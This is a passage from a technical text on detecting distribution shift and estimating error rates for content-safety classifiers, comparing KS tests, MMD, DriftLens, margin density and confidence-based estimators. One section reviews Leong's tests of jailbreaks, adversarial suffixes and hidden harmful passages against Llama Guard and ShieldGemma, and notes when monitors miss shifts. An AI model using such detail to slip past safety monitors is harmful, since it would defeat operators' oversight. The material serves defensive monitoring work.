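Later work builds on a comparison of these three methods by Rabanser and colleagues, who used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. They left the training data unchanged and altered the test images in ten ways, including added noise, rotation and zoom, adversarial changes (small alterations computed to fool a classifier) and the removal of some or all images of one class. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They ran the detectors on between 10 and 10,000 test images, but used at most 1,000 for MMD because of the computation it requires.

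The tests also varied in the representation they used. Some ran on raw pixels, and others on 32 numbers from a standard compression method or an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code. Others used the image classifier's softmax output, the probabilities it assigns to the ten classes. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the combinations detected at a 5% significance level.

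| Test and representation | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on autoencoder codes (untrained network) | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the softmax outputs did best overall. Ten outputs need only a mild Bonferroni correction, and they capture the features the classifier uses. Surprisingly, across the various representations, separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, presumably because half of them must be used for training.

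The averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. At 1,000 images, the tests on softmax outputs detected large rotations, translations and zooms 97% of the time, but the removal of images from one class only 40% of the time. Even with 10,000 images, they missed faint noise 90% of the time. Each of these figures comes from just 30 comparisons (two collections, three proportions and five random splits). The amount of data changed explains much of the gap. A class makes up a tenth of the images, so removing a tenth of that class changes 1% of the data. Across all the shifts, detection at 1,000 images fell from 84% when the alteration was complete to 54% when it affected 10%.

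Pullu and colleagues later repeated the KS and MMD experiments on raw pixels and random projections. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, so the main figures are reproducible. Detection also depended heavily on the representation. At 1,000 images, KS tests on raw CIFAR-10 pixels detected none of the adversarial changes and MMD detected 7%, whereas the original tests on softmax outputs had detected 83% over both collections. This is expected because this kind of attack barely alters the pixels but is designed to alter the outputs.

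Two of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. One was in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the reference sample had only angles from 0° to 175° and the window only angles from 180° to 355°, the tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The other was between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which should be alike. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a KS test on them gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Researchers had used this split for two decades with no harm from the difference.

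### Why high dimensions weaken the tests

MMD once had a reputation for coping well with high-dimensional data. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traced this partly to a confusion about estimation error. The error in estimating MMD does not grow with the number of dimensions, but the true MMD can shrink, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero. Some simulations had also shifted the mean of every coordinate, so each added dimension made the two distributions easier to tell apart. When Reddi and colleagues held the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions constant, MMD's power (its chance of detecting a real difference) fell as dimensions were added, whatever the bandwidth. The median bandwidth was the best choice for normal distributions but not for Laplace distributions, which have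 heavier tails.

A rough calculation shows how much extra coordinates can weaken the test. Suppose all coordinates are independent with a standard deviation of 1, each sample has 1,000 items, and the mean of one coordinate moves by 0.3. With the median bandwidth, MMD behaves much like the squared distance between the two average embeddings. The shift adds 0.3² = 0.09 to that distance. Sampling variation across all d coordinates adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 × √(2d), which is 0.016 for 32 coordinates and 0.078 for 768. The probability of detecting the shift at the 5% level drops from about 98% with 32 coordinates to about 31% with 768.

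Separate KS tests on all 768 coordinates would detect this shift more than 75% of the time, because the whole shift is in a single coordinate. They would almost always miss a shift of the same total size spread evenly over all the coordinates, but MMD would still have a 31% chance of detecting it. Each method suits a different kind of change, which may be why neither clearly won in the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues.

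There is therefore a strong case for reducing the number of dimensions first. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the reference sample varies most and drops the others. But it may drop the direction in which the inputs have shifted. The 98% in the calculation above applies only if the moving coordinate is among the 32 that remain, and a new kind of abuse may well differ from old traffic in a direction in which old traffic hardly varied. Random projections carry a similar risk. In the replication by Pullu and colleagues, KS tests on 32 random projections were the least sensitive to noise. Even when the noise affected every image, the median p-value stayed above 5% with 1,000 images.

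Changing the test can also help. Zakharov and colleagues compared tests on samples of 250 items in up to 2,500 dimensions. MMD was among the best at detecting a change in the mean, and their nearest-neighbour count was the best at detecting a change in spread.

### DriftLens

Greco and colleagues built DriftLens, a detector that combines PCA with a much cheaper distance. It reduces the embeddings to 150 dimensions or so and summarises each sample by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The Fréchet distance between the reference sample (r) and the window (w) is then

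‖μ_r − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_w − 2√(Σ_r Σ_w))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. To set the alarm level, DriftLens draws 10,000 random windows from held-out data without drift, measures the distance of each from the reference sample, discards the largest 1% and takes the highest that remains. It repeats the whole procedure for each predicted class, so an operator can see which class has changed.

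The experiments covered 17 combinations of data set and classifier for text, images and speech. In most of them, the drift consisted of items from a class missing from the training data, and these items made up 5% to 20% of a window. Greco and colleagues scored each detector by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on windows with drift and on windows without, so a detector that always raises an alarm scores zero. On the larger data sets, DriftLens averaged 0.82, against 0.57 for MMD and 0.56 for KS tests. On the smaller ones, DriftLens averaged 0.92, against 0.69 for MMD and 0.42 for KS tests. DriftLens was the best detector in 15 of the 17 cases, ran at least five times faster than the others and never took more than 0.2 seconds per window.

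Part of this lead probably comes from how each method set its alarm level. The KS tests compared new items with the classifier's training data, and neural networks often represent items they have trained on a little differently from fresh ones. A sensitive test will detect that difference even without drift, which would fit the many false alarms that KS tests raised on some image data, especially with larger windows. DriftLens also took its reference distribution from the training data, but it set its alarm level using held-out data, which allowed for the difference. An operator can get much of the same benefit by using a held-out reference sample with any test.

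For a content filter, DriftLens is also limited because it uses only the means and covariances of the distribution, and because its windows had roughly equal numbers of each class, unlike traffic in which 1% of items are harmful.

### Small windows and very large ones

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested how well standard software detects drift in the small windows of images that a drone could collect in flight. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others. Accuracy fell in every case, and the largest drop was from 98.2% to 84.4%, for a small network. They then ran two-sample tests on embeddings in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with window size, but the Cramér–von Mises test, which is related to the KS test, did well even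 with 16 images.

That result is encouraging, but every image in those windows came from the new collection. The experiment also measured detection only on shifted windows, so a test that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score. The speed of the KS test also depended on the software library.

The study also tested methods that score how unusual each image looks on its own. These were much weaker, and had to flag at least 83% of the ordinary images to catch 95% of those from the new collection. A window can be clearly abnormal even when hardly any single item in it is. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses this to detect people who copy a commercial language model by sending it many queries, each of them plausible on its own.

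Pullu and colleagues tested drift detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They added an artificial outcome column, changed its relationship to the other columns partway through, and included it in the data given to the tests. KS tests run separately on each column raised an alarm on every batch, with or without the change. The table contained identifier columns, and the tests used the first rows of each batch instead of a random sample, so the identifiers always looked completely different. This was the main reason for the constant alarms, rather than the size of the data.

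An approximate version of MMD worked better. It replaces each row with 200 random wave-like functions of its values and compares their averages, so its running time grows linearly with the number of rows rather than quadratically. It took 2.7 seconds on a batch of 2.75 million rows, while exact MMD took 36 seconds on a subsample of 3,000. The alarm threshold was based on 29 batches from before the change. When the change was strong, the approximate test detected 80% of affected batches and raised false alarms on 3% of unaffected batches. The test was unreliable when the change altered fewer than 0.6% of outcomes.

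### Testing continuously

A monitor that runs a test every hour at the 5% level will raise more than one false alarm a day. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, adapted the domain classifier to avoid this. Before each new item arrives, their method guesses from past items when a change may have happened and trains a classifier f to separate the items before that point from those after it. The return on the new item x is

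r = f(x) − (average of f over a stored calibration set)

and the running total M then becomes (1 + M)(1 + λr), where λ is a small constant. Without drift the average return is zero, so M grows by about 1 per item on average. If there is drift and f has learned to recognise it, returns are positive and M grows exponentially. An alarm at M = 1,000 therefore means that false alarms come at least 1,000 items apart on average, provided that the calibration set is large enough.

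For the example filter, that setting would still allow 100 false alarms a day. Reducing this to one a month would require an alarm level of about three million, and probably a far larger calibration set than the 30 items that were enough in the experiments.

The tests used restaurant reviews, photographs of birds and clinical notes drafted by AI. The share of reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. Monitors that learned what to measure generally detected such changes sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. The researchers set one fixed monitor to track ambience, but it did poorly on the reviews because a few example sentences about ambience gave a poor estimate of the right direction in embedding space.

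The fastest monitor for the reviews used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere, and tracked the answers instead of embeddings. For the clinical notes, where an update had changed the structure of whole drafts, monitoring embeddings was faster. The hospital's staff still found the questions more useful because the answers described what had changed.

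### Choosing a test

| Test | Data needed | Cost | What an alarm reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each coordinate | Hundreds of items if the change is concentrated in a few coordinates, far more if it is spread out | Low | Which coordinates moved, though these rarely have a meaning |
| MMD | Hundreds of items for large changes, more in high dimensions | Grows with the square of the sample size, unless approximated | Only that the samples differ |
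| Domain classifier | Usually 1,000 items or more | A new model for each comparison | Which items look least like the reference sample |
| DriftLens | More items than dimensions kept, plus drift-free data to set the alarm level | Very low after set-up | How far the data have moved, and in which predicted class |

The last column may matter most to an operator who has to act on an alarm. A domain classifier needs more data than the other tests, but it produces a list of unusual items, and a reviewer can label a few of them to check whether the deployed classifier still gets them right. An operator could reasonably run a test that takes little compute on every window and train a domain classifier only after an alarm.

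Changes in rare harms are difficult to detect with any of these tests. In the example filter, 1% of items are harmful, so even if all of them changed character, 99% of the window would look the same. The smallest change that Greco and colleagues tried affected 5% of a window. Testing each predicted class separately, as DriftLens does, helps with the harmful items that the filter blocks. They make up 48% of blocked items, so a change among them should be easy to detect. Separate testing does not help with the harmful items that the filter misses, because they make up only 0.1% of passed items.

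## Tracking the distribution of scores and confidence

A test on embeddings reacts to any change in the inputs, including many that don't affect the classifier's decisions. The classifier's score reflects only what the classifier uses, and collecting it takes no extra work. KS tests on a classifier's outputs also did best overall in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues.

### Five signals and how to compute them

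Let s be an item's score in log-odds and p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) the corresponding probability of harm. An operator can compute five indicators from these alone:

- KS distance: the KS statistic for the reference scores and the window's scores.
- Flag rate: the share of items whose score reaches the threshold.
- Mean confidence: the average of max(p, 1 − p), the probability of the class the classifier thinks likelier. It lies between 0.5 and 1.
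- Mean entropy: the average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for an item at even odds and 0 for one the classifier is certain about.
- Margin density: the share of items that score close to the boundary between the classes.

With only two classes, an operator gains little by tracking both confidence and entropy. They carry the same information about any single item, since both depend only on how far the predicted probability p is from 0.5. Few people track either one, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of more than 130 sources, lists three sources for confidence and one for entropy.

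The alarm levels can come from simulation. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which monitors language models that choose among fixed options, sets each level so that at most 5% of simulated streams without a shift raise an alarm. Its version of the flag rate is a chi-square test that compares how often each label was predicted in the latest 50 items with that label's usual frequency. Fifty items would be too few for the example filter, which flags about one item in 53.

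### Which changes move them

The table shows what four changes would do to the example filter. "Near the threshold" means within 0.5 of it.

| Change | KS distance | Flag rate | Mean confidence | Mean entropy | Near the threshold | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.89% | 0.678 | 0.858 | 3.3% | 90% |
| Prevalence doubles to 2% | 0.009 | 2.78% | 0.681 | 0.852 | 3.4% | 90% |
| A new harmless topic, with an average score of 1.5, takes up a tenth of traffic | 0.055 | 3.8% | 0.689 | 0.838 | 5.8% | 90% |
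| Half the harmful items start to score like harmless ones | 0.005 | 1.45% | 0.676 | 0.862 | 3.2% | 45.5% |
| The policy changes but the posts do not | 0 | 1.89% | 0.678 | 0.858 | 3.3% | may change |

The flag rate is far more sensitive than the KS distance to changes in rare harms. If prevalence doubles between two samples of equal size, the KS distance reaches its 5% critical value only at about 43,000 items per sample, while a test on the flag rate reaches its 5% critical value at about 2,200. The KS test is less sensitive because it has to allow for random variation in the middle of the distribution, where that variation is largest, while harmful items are in the upper tail.

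A lower flag rate is hard to interpret. If half the harmful items start to score like harmless ones, recall halves, but the scores and all five signals would be the same as if half the harmful items had disappeared.

Mean confidence can even rise as errors increase. With the new harmless topic, the filter blocks about 2,900 harmless posts a day, up from 990, and mean confidence rises. Confidence measures distance from even odds, but this filter's threshold is at a predicted probability of 91%, so posts that drift up towards the threshold count as more confident predictions. If the threshold were at 50%, the same kind of drift would lower confidence. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that confidence and entropy may work less well for poorly calibrated models, and this is one way that can happen. Methods that estimate accuracy from confidence have the same problem.

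No signal moves in the last row, because the classifier gives the same posts the same scores. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, confirmed this on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. Changing only the repayment outcomes moved none of the four monitors, which tracked scores, features, entropy and confidence, because none of them uses outcomes. Changing the borrowers' features raised the PSI of the scores by up to 0.92. Solozobov made the same change to the features with and without altered outcomes, and the monitors cannot distinguish the two cases. Ordinary drift over the 11 years of data also pushed the combined severity score to its ceiling in the later periods, so it stopped being informative, although the separate measures remained so.

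A stable score distribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for a classifier to be reliable. When the positive class becomes twice as common, the distribution changes even though the classifier is as good as before. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it calls a stable distribution "necessary but not sufficient" for reliability.

### Margin density

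In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) argued that changes far from a classifier's boundary seldom cause errors, so a monitor should ignore them and watch the region near the boundary. For a linear support vector machine, which places its boundary to leave a wide gap between two classes, they counted the items with |w·x + b| ≤ 1, where x is the item's feature vector and w and b are the learned weights and offset. For classifiers that give probabilities, they counted items whose two class probabilities differ by at most 0.5, which means both are between 0.25 and 0.75.

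That second definition assumes a threshold near 50%. In the example filter, it would put 72% of all traffic inside the margin but leave the filter's threshold outside it. An operator should centre the margin on the threshold in use, as in the table.

Their detector, MD3, works in four steps:

1. Estimate the usual margin density and its standard deviation by cross-validation on the training data.
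2. After each new item, update a running average, MD_t = λ MD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) S_t, where S_t is 1 if the item is in the margin and 0 otherwise. With λ = (N − 1)/N, the average reflects roughly the last N items.
3. Suspect drift if the average is more than two standard deviations from its usual value, in either direction.
4. Request labels for the next N items, and retrain only if accuracy has dropped significantly.

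MD3 therefore uses margin density to decide when labels are worth buying, and the labels decide whether anything is wrong.

Tests on small artificial data sets show that margin density can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, but also that it can fall or hardly move while a classifier gets much worse. Two shifts, one away from the decision boundary and one towards it, changed the features equally by a standard measure of distance. The shift away caused no errors, and margin density barely moved. The shift towards the boundary raised the error rate by 5 percentage points and margin density by 42. But when all the features changed at once, the error rate rose by 50 points while margin density fell by only 5. In another case, with tightly packed classes, the error rate rose by 41 points and margin density fell by 72.

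Sethi and Kantardzic's method detects drift by tracking samples that fall in the classifier's margin. When a classifier spreads its weight over many features, samples fall there if some features change and the others don't, because the features then point to different classes. The method therefore depends on some features staying the same, and Sethi and Kantardzic consider simultaneous change in all features rare. The method can fail when the classifier relies on few features. With a logistic regression trained to use as few as possible, it detected no drift in a stream of phishing data.

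On four streams of spam, phishing and network-intrusion data, the support vector machine version of MD3 kept accuracy within 1.3 percentage points, on average, of a detector that used every label, while requesting labels for only 5% to 19% of items. It raised six alarms, two of them false, while a detector that compared feature distributions raised twelve, seven of them false. However, MD3 found only one drift in the phishing data, where the fully labelled detector found two.

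### Four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift

Leong ran the most extensive test of score monitoring on safety classifiers, using four models. Two were small models with 86 million parameters each, a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, were language models about a hundred times larger.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five collections:

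- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- real jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety rules
- harmful prompts ending in a string of tokens that an optimiser had chosen to fool a classifier

Leong used 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs. The monitor kept the first 100 or 200 scores as a fixed reference sample and computed the KS distance after every new prompt. To set the alarm level, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest KS distance in each, and took the 97th percentile of those distances.

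A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and a paired control stream without a shift raised no alarm. The monitor met both conditions in 694 runs, or 86.8%. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the other 13.2% of runs had false alarms rather than missed shifts. In 68 runs the alarm came before the shift, and in 45 the control stream triggered an alarm, with 7 runs counted in both groups. The 86.8% therefore mostly reflects how often false alarms occurred. They occurred in 2.0% of control streams for Text-Moderation and 9.5% for DeBERTa. Each control stream has 500 prompts, so at the example filter's 100,000 items a day, those rates would mean roughly 4 to 19 false alarms daily. The true rates may differ because the control prompts were also among those used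 to set the alarm levels.

Speed varied a great deal. The table gives the mean number of shifted prompts before the alarm, averaged over both window sizes.

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long text | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
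| Adversarial ending | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Paraphrases took two to three times as long to detect with the large models as with the small ones. Adversarial endings took the longest of any shift to detect with DeBERTa but were among the quickest to detect with the large models. An operator who replaces a classifier therefore cannot assume that the old monitor settings will detect the same shifts as quickly.

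The shortest delays follow from how the KS distance is calculated. In one of Leong's experiments with DeBERTa and a window of 100, the alarm level was 0.292. If every new prompt scores above every reference prompt, each one widens the gap by 0.01, and the alarm comes after about 30 prompts. Delays are longer when some of the new prompts get ordinary scores. The calculation also means that a new kind of prompt will rarely set off this monitor if it makes up less than about 29% of traffic. Increasing the reference sample from 100 scores to 500 lowered the alarm level to 0.187, and the monitor then detected a paraphrase shift affecting 30% of traffic in all ten test streams instead of four.

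Leong investigated why some classifiers are easier to monitor. Across the four classifiers, delay was closely correlated with the spread of scores on harmless prompts (r = 0.97). Among six versions of DeBERTa, the correlation was only 0.21, so the spread probably isn't the cause.

### What the detections measured

Leong says the benchmark does not measure lost accuracy, because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were all harmless. This limitation is serious because the alarm can go off when a classifier gives paraphrased threats high scores, which shifts the score distribution even though the classifier is classifying them correctly. The shifts that matter most for a barrier occur when harmful prompts get low scores, and DeBERTa's monitor nearly always missed a set of prompts that DeBERTa had misclassified.

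Leong also documents defects in the collections. About 14% to 20% of the paraphrases and 20% to 30% of the Singlish prompts were refusals by the model meant to rewrite them. The software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long examples. For the small models, the monitor detected these examples about as fast as anything else, which is more evidence that an alarm does not imply harm.

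Leong also applied MMD to the classifiers' embeddings on a subset of 120 runs, and it raised an alarm at the first opportunity in every run. The comparison with the KS test is biased towards MMD, because MMD was tested only on windows full of shifted prompts, while the KS test was applied to windows that still contained old ones. MMD's false-alarm rate ranged from 0% for ShieldGemma to 10% for Llama Guard, based on only 30 windows per classifier.

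### Why a failing classifier can stay confident

Confidence can also stay fairly high when a classifier has stopped working altogether. In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, noise in the embeddings reduced a toxicity classifier's ROC-AUC to chance level, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier, a logistic regression for online comments, made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. (The paper also reports that 38.4% of all test comments were confidently misclassified at an accuracy of 51.7%, which would make the share about 80%.)

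A linear classifier computes the score w·z + b for an embedding z and converts it into a probability. If the embedding moves by ε, the score changes by w·ε, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose a toxic comment has a score of 3, which gives a 95% predicted probability of being toxic. If a perturbation lowers the score by 6, to −3, the classifier becomes 95% confident that the comment is harmless. Confidence depends only on distance from the boundary, so it can stay high even when an embedding is unlike anything in the training data.

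Sahoo and colleagues conclude that monitoring average confidence will not reliably detect such a breakdown, but in their own data, a monitor that compared current confidence with past confidence would have raised an alarm almost at once. Confidence always lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.25. The difference between the means of two samples of 100 comments then has a standard deviation of at most 0.035, and the drop of 0.12 was more than three times that. Someone who judged 0.73 acceptable on its own would have missed the failure. Even the alarm would not have shown that the classifier was now guessing.

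### One degree or thirty-one

The classifier broke under a perturbation of σ = 0.02, which the paper describes as a turn of about one degree. The appendix defines more than one kind of perturbation, and the size of the turn depends on which one σ refers to. If the turn is about one degree, the classifier is extremely fragile.

In "directional" drift, every embedding moves by σ times the same unit vector. The embeddings also have length 1, so at σ = 0.02 this rotates them by at most arctan(0.02), or 1.1 degrees. In "Gaussian" drift, each of the 896 coordinates receives its own random noise with standard deviation σ. At the same σ, that noise is about 0.6 times as long as the embedding and nearly perpendicular to it, so it rotates the embedding by arctan(0.60), or about 31 degrees. At σ = 0.028, where the paper reports an ROC-AUC of 49.75%, the rotation is 40 degrees.

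The one-degree version should barely lower the ROC-AUC. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking of comments stays the same apart from a slight effect of rescaling the embeddings to length 1. But Sahoo and colleagues report near-chance results for directional drift too, which suggests that their code did not follow the formula.

Their explanation of the collapse is also incomplete. In the appendix, they calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.8 at σ = 0.02, from a typical score of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. Noise of that size would reverse only about 5% of decisions. The calculation leaves out a step in which the classifier divides each coordinate by its usual standard deviation. In a vector of length 1 with 896 coordinates, that standard deviation is typically 0.033 or less, so noise of 0.02 is at least 60% of a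 typical coordinate's normal variation, which probably explains much of the collapse.

It is unclear how often a real update would do this. According to the appendix, the perturbations may not resemble real ones, and the size of drift in production updates is unknown. Independent noise is an especially harsh test because it moves the embeddings of identical comments in different directions, whereas a new embedding model gives identical comments identical embeddings and usually keeps similar ones close together.

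Evidence from real model updates is more reassuring. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the internal activations of four language models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. In the reasoning models, the activations for a given prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with the originals, or angles of 16 to 38 degrees, which is about the size of the Gaussian perturbation at σ = 0.02. Yet the classifiers still separated harmful from safe requests about as well as before, with ROC-AUC on the main test set changing by only −0.011 to +0.027 across all the successors.

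The successors were all derived from the model on which Tsatsos had trained the classifier, so the result is weak evidence about switching to an unrelated embedding model. ROC-AUC also does not depend on the threshold, and a classifier can rank inputs in the same order while its scores all move up or down.

### Whether an embedding test would have noticed

Sahoo and colleagues ask whether monitoring the length of the embeddings could prevent such failures, but they did not run a drift test on the embeddings. Monitoring length could not work in their set-up, because they rescale every embedding to length 1 after adding the noise. The length before rescaling would have been informative, since the noise makes a typical embedding about 17% longer.

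A two-sample test would very likely have detected the Gaussian noise. For a coordinate that normally has a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise and rescaling would raise it to about 0.019, creating a gap of about 15 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions. With 1,000 items in each sample, separate KS tests on all 896 coordinates can detect a gap of about 10 points. The tests would miss the noise only if the embeddings already pointed evenly in all directions, which language-model embeddings generally do not.

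But the same test would also raise an alarm after the updates Tsatsos studied, even though the classifiers kept working. It detects a change in the embeddings, which an operator who has just installed a new embedding model already knows about.

Stored labelled posts provide a better check on an embedding model update than score distributions do. The update changes the classifier's inputs but not the posts or the policy, so the old labels remain correct. Before sending live traffic to the new version, the operator can use it to embed these posts and measure recall and the false positive rate at the current threshold.

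## Estimating the error rate from unlabelled data

Stored labels do not apply directly to new posts. To estimate the error rate on new posts, and not only detect whether they differ from old ones, an operator has to combine the old labels with an assumption about what has stayed the same. The estimate can be expressed in useful units, such as a recall of 85% or 200 missed posts a day, but its accuracy depends on how well the assumption holds.

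### Averaging the classifier's confidence

The simplest estimate uses the classifier's own probabilities. If a calibrated classifier makes four decisions with confidences of 0.99, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.71, then 3.4 of them will be right on average, which is an accuracy of 85%. For n decisions with confidences c₁ to cₙ,

estimated accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) proved that this estimate, known as average confidence, is unbiased and approaches the true accuracy as n grows if the classifier is calibrated on the new data. They also derived a confidence interval from the Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes when each trial has its own probability. In simulations with calibrated scores and batches of 100 to 500 items, the 95% interval contained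 the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

Few classifiers are calibrated from the start, so an operator first fits a calibration map, which converts raw scores into probabilities that match the frequencies in old labelled data. Two other estimates are meant for cases where the map is imperfect.

**Difference of confidences** assumes that the classifier is as overconfident now as it was before:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

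If a classifier had an accuracy of 92% and an average confidence of 97%, it was overconfident by 5 points. If its average confidence is now 93%, subtracting those 5 points gives an estimated accuracy of 88%, whereas average confidence alone would give 93%. This correction can also help when miscalibration shrinks, although Kivimäki and colleagues state that it helps only if miscalibration grows in the same direction. For example, if a classifier was overconfident by 5 points and is now overconfident by 4, average confidence is wrong by 4 points and the corrected estimate by 1.

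**Average thresholded confidence** comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out labelled data.
2. Find the confidence t such that the share of those items below t equals the error rate.
3. Estimate the error rate on new data as the share of new items below t.

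If the classifier's error rate on the old data was 8%, the threshold t is the confidence score below which 8% of the old items fall. If 13% of new items score below t, the estimated error rate is 13%. The method assumes that the share of items below t still equals the error rate after the shift.

Garg and colleagues compared the three estimates on images and text. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after they recalibrated each classifier on old data.

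| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, classified by toxicity | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

The thresholded estimate was the most accurate throughout, but it was still 7 points off on toxic comments. All the methods did much worse on new subgroups, meaning varieties of a known class that were absent from the training data. A new form of harassment poses the same problem for a content filter.

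Kivimäki and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They trained seven standard classifiers, such as random forests, on artificial data with two features, then raised the share of hard-to-classify items from 20% to 60%. They used batches of 500 items, which are closer in size to what a monitor would see than the large data sets in earlier studies. When a straight line separated the classes, the mean error was 1.3 points for average confidence after calibration, 1.6 for difference of confidences and 4.9 for thresholded confidence. An error of about 1 point is close to the best possible, because the accuracy of a 90%-accurate classifier varies by about that much between batches of 500.

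Thresholded confidence performs poorly partly because it treats every item below t as an error. If a shift lowers the confidence of some decisions from 99% to 75%, they may all fall below t and count as wrong, although three quarters of them are right. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated scores, the method increasingly underestimated accuracy as the shift grew.

For average confidence after calibration, the error of the estimate was almost perfectly correlated with the classifier's calibration error (r = 0.98 and 0.99 in the two scenarios). The method therefore works if the classifier stays calibrated after the shift, which it did not in one scenario. The correct labels there depended on distance from a circle, which logistic regression cannot represent because it separates classes with a straight line. As hard items became more common, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, but the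 estimate was still about 79%, 26.8 points too high.

That scenario involved a pure covariate shift, but the classifier still lost its calibration, because calibration is a property of all the items that share a score. If hard items replace easy ones at a given score, the old frequency for that score no longer applies.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, deal with this by recalibrating for the new data. Their method, PAPE, weights the old labelled items so that together they resemble the new ones, refits the calibration map with those weights and then estimates performance from the new probabilities. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, reports that PAPE gave the best estimates of all the methods tested on more than 900 combinations of census data sets and models. PAPE has no guarantee under concept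 shift or for inputs outside the range of the old data. For example, weighting cannot help with a new code for threats if no old item resembles it.

### From accuracy to recall

Accuracy barely reflects the failures of a filter for rare harms. When half the harmful items reaching the example filter start to score like harmless ones, recall halves, but accuracy falls only from 98.9% to 98.5%. That drop is smaller than every average error reported above.

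Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, extend average confidence to recall and other measures. If pᵢ is the calibrated probability that item i is harmful, then

- estimated harmful items caught = sum of pᵢ over flagged items
- estimated harmful items missed = sum of pᵢ over passed items
- estimated recall = caught / (caught + missed)

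For the example filter, the correct calibration map on old data converts a score s to log-odds of 3.61s − 11.11, which gives a probability of about 6% at the threshold. The table shows what the method would report for a day's traffic if the operator kept using this map.

| Change | True recall | Estimated recall | True misses | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 100 | 100 |
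| Prevalence doubles to 2% | 90% | 94% | 200 | 101 |
| A new harmless topic, with an average score of 1.5, takes up a tenth of traffic | 90% | 91% | 100 | 150 |
| Half the harmful items start to score like harmless ones | 45.5% | 85% | 545 | 99 |

When prevalence doubles, an item with a given score is more likely to be harmful than before, so the old map's probabilities are too low. The estimated number of misses barely changes, although the true number doubles. In the last row, the estimate falls slightly while the true number rises more than fivefold, because the map still gives the disguised items the tiny probabilities appropriate for harmless ones.

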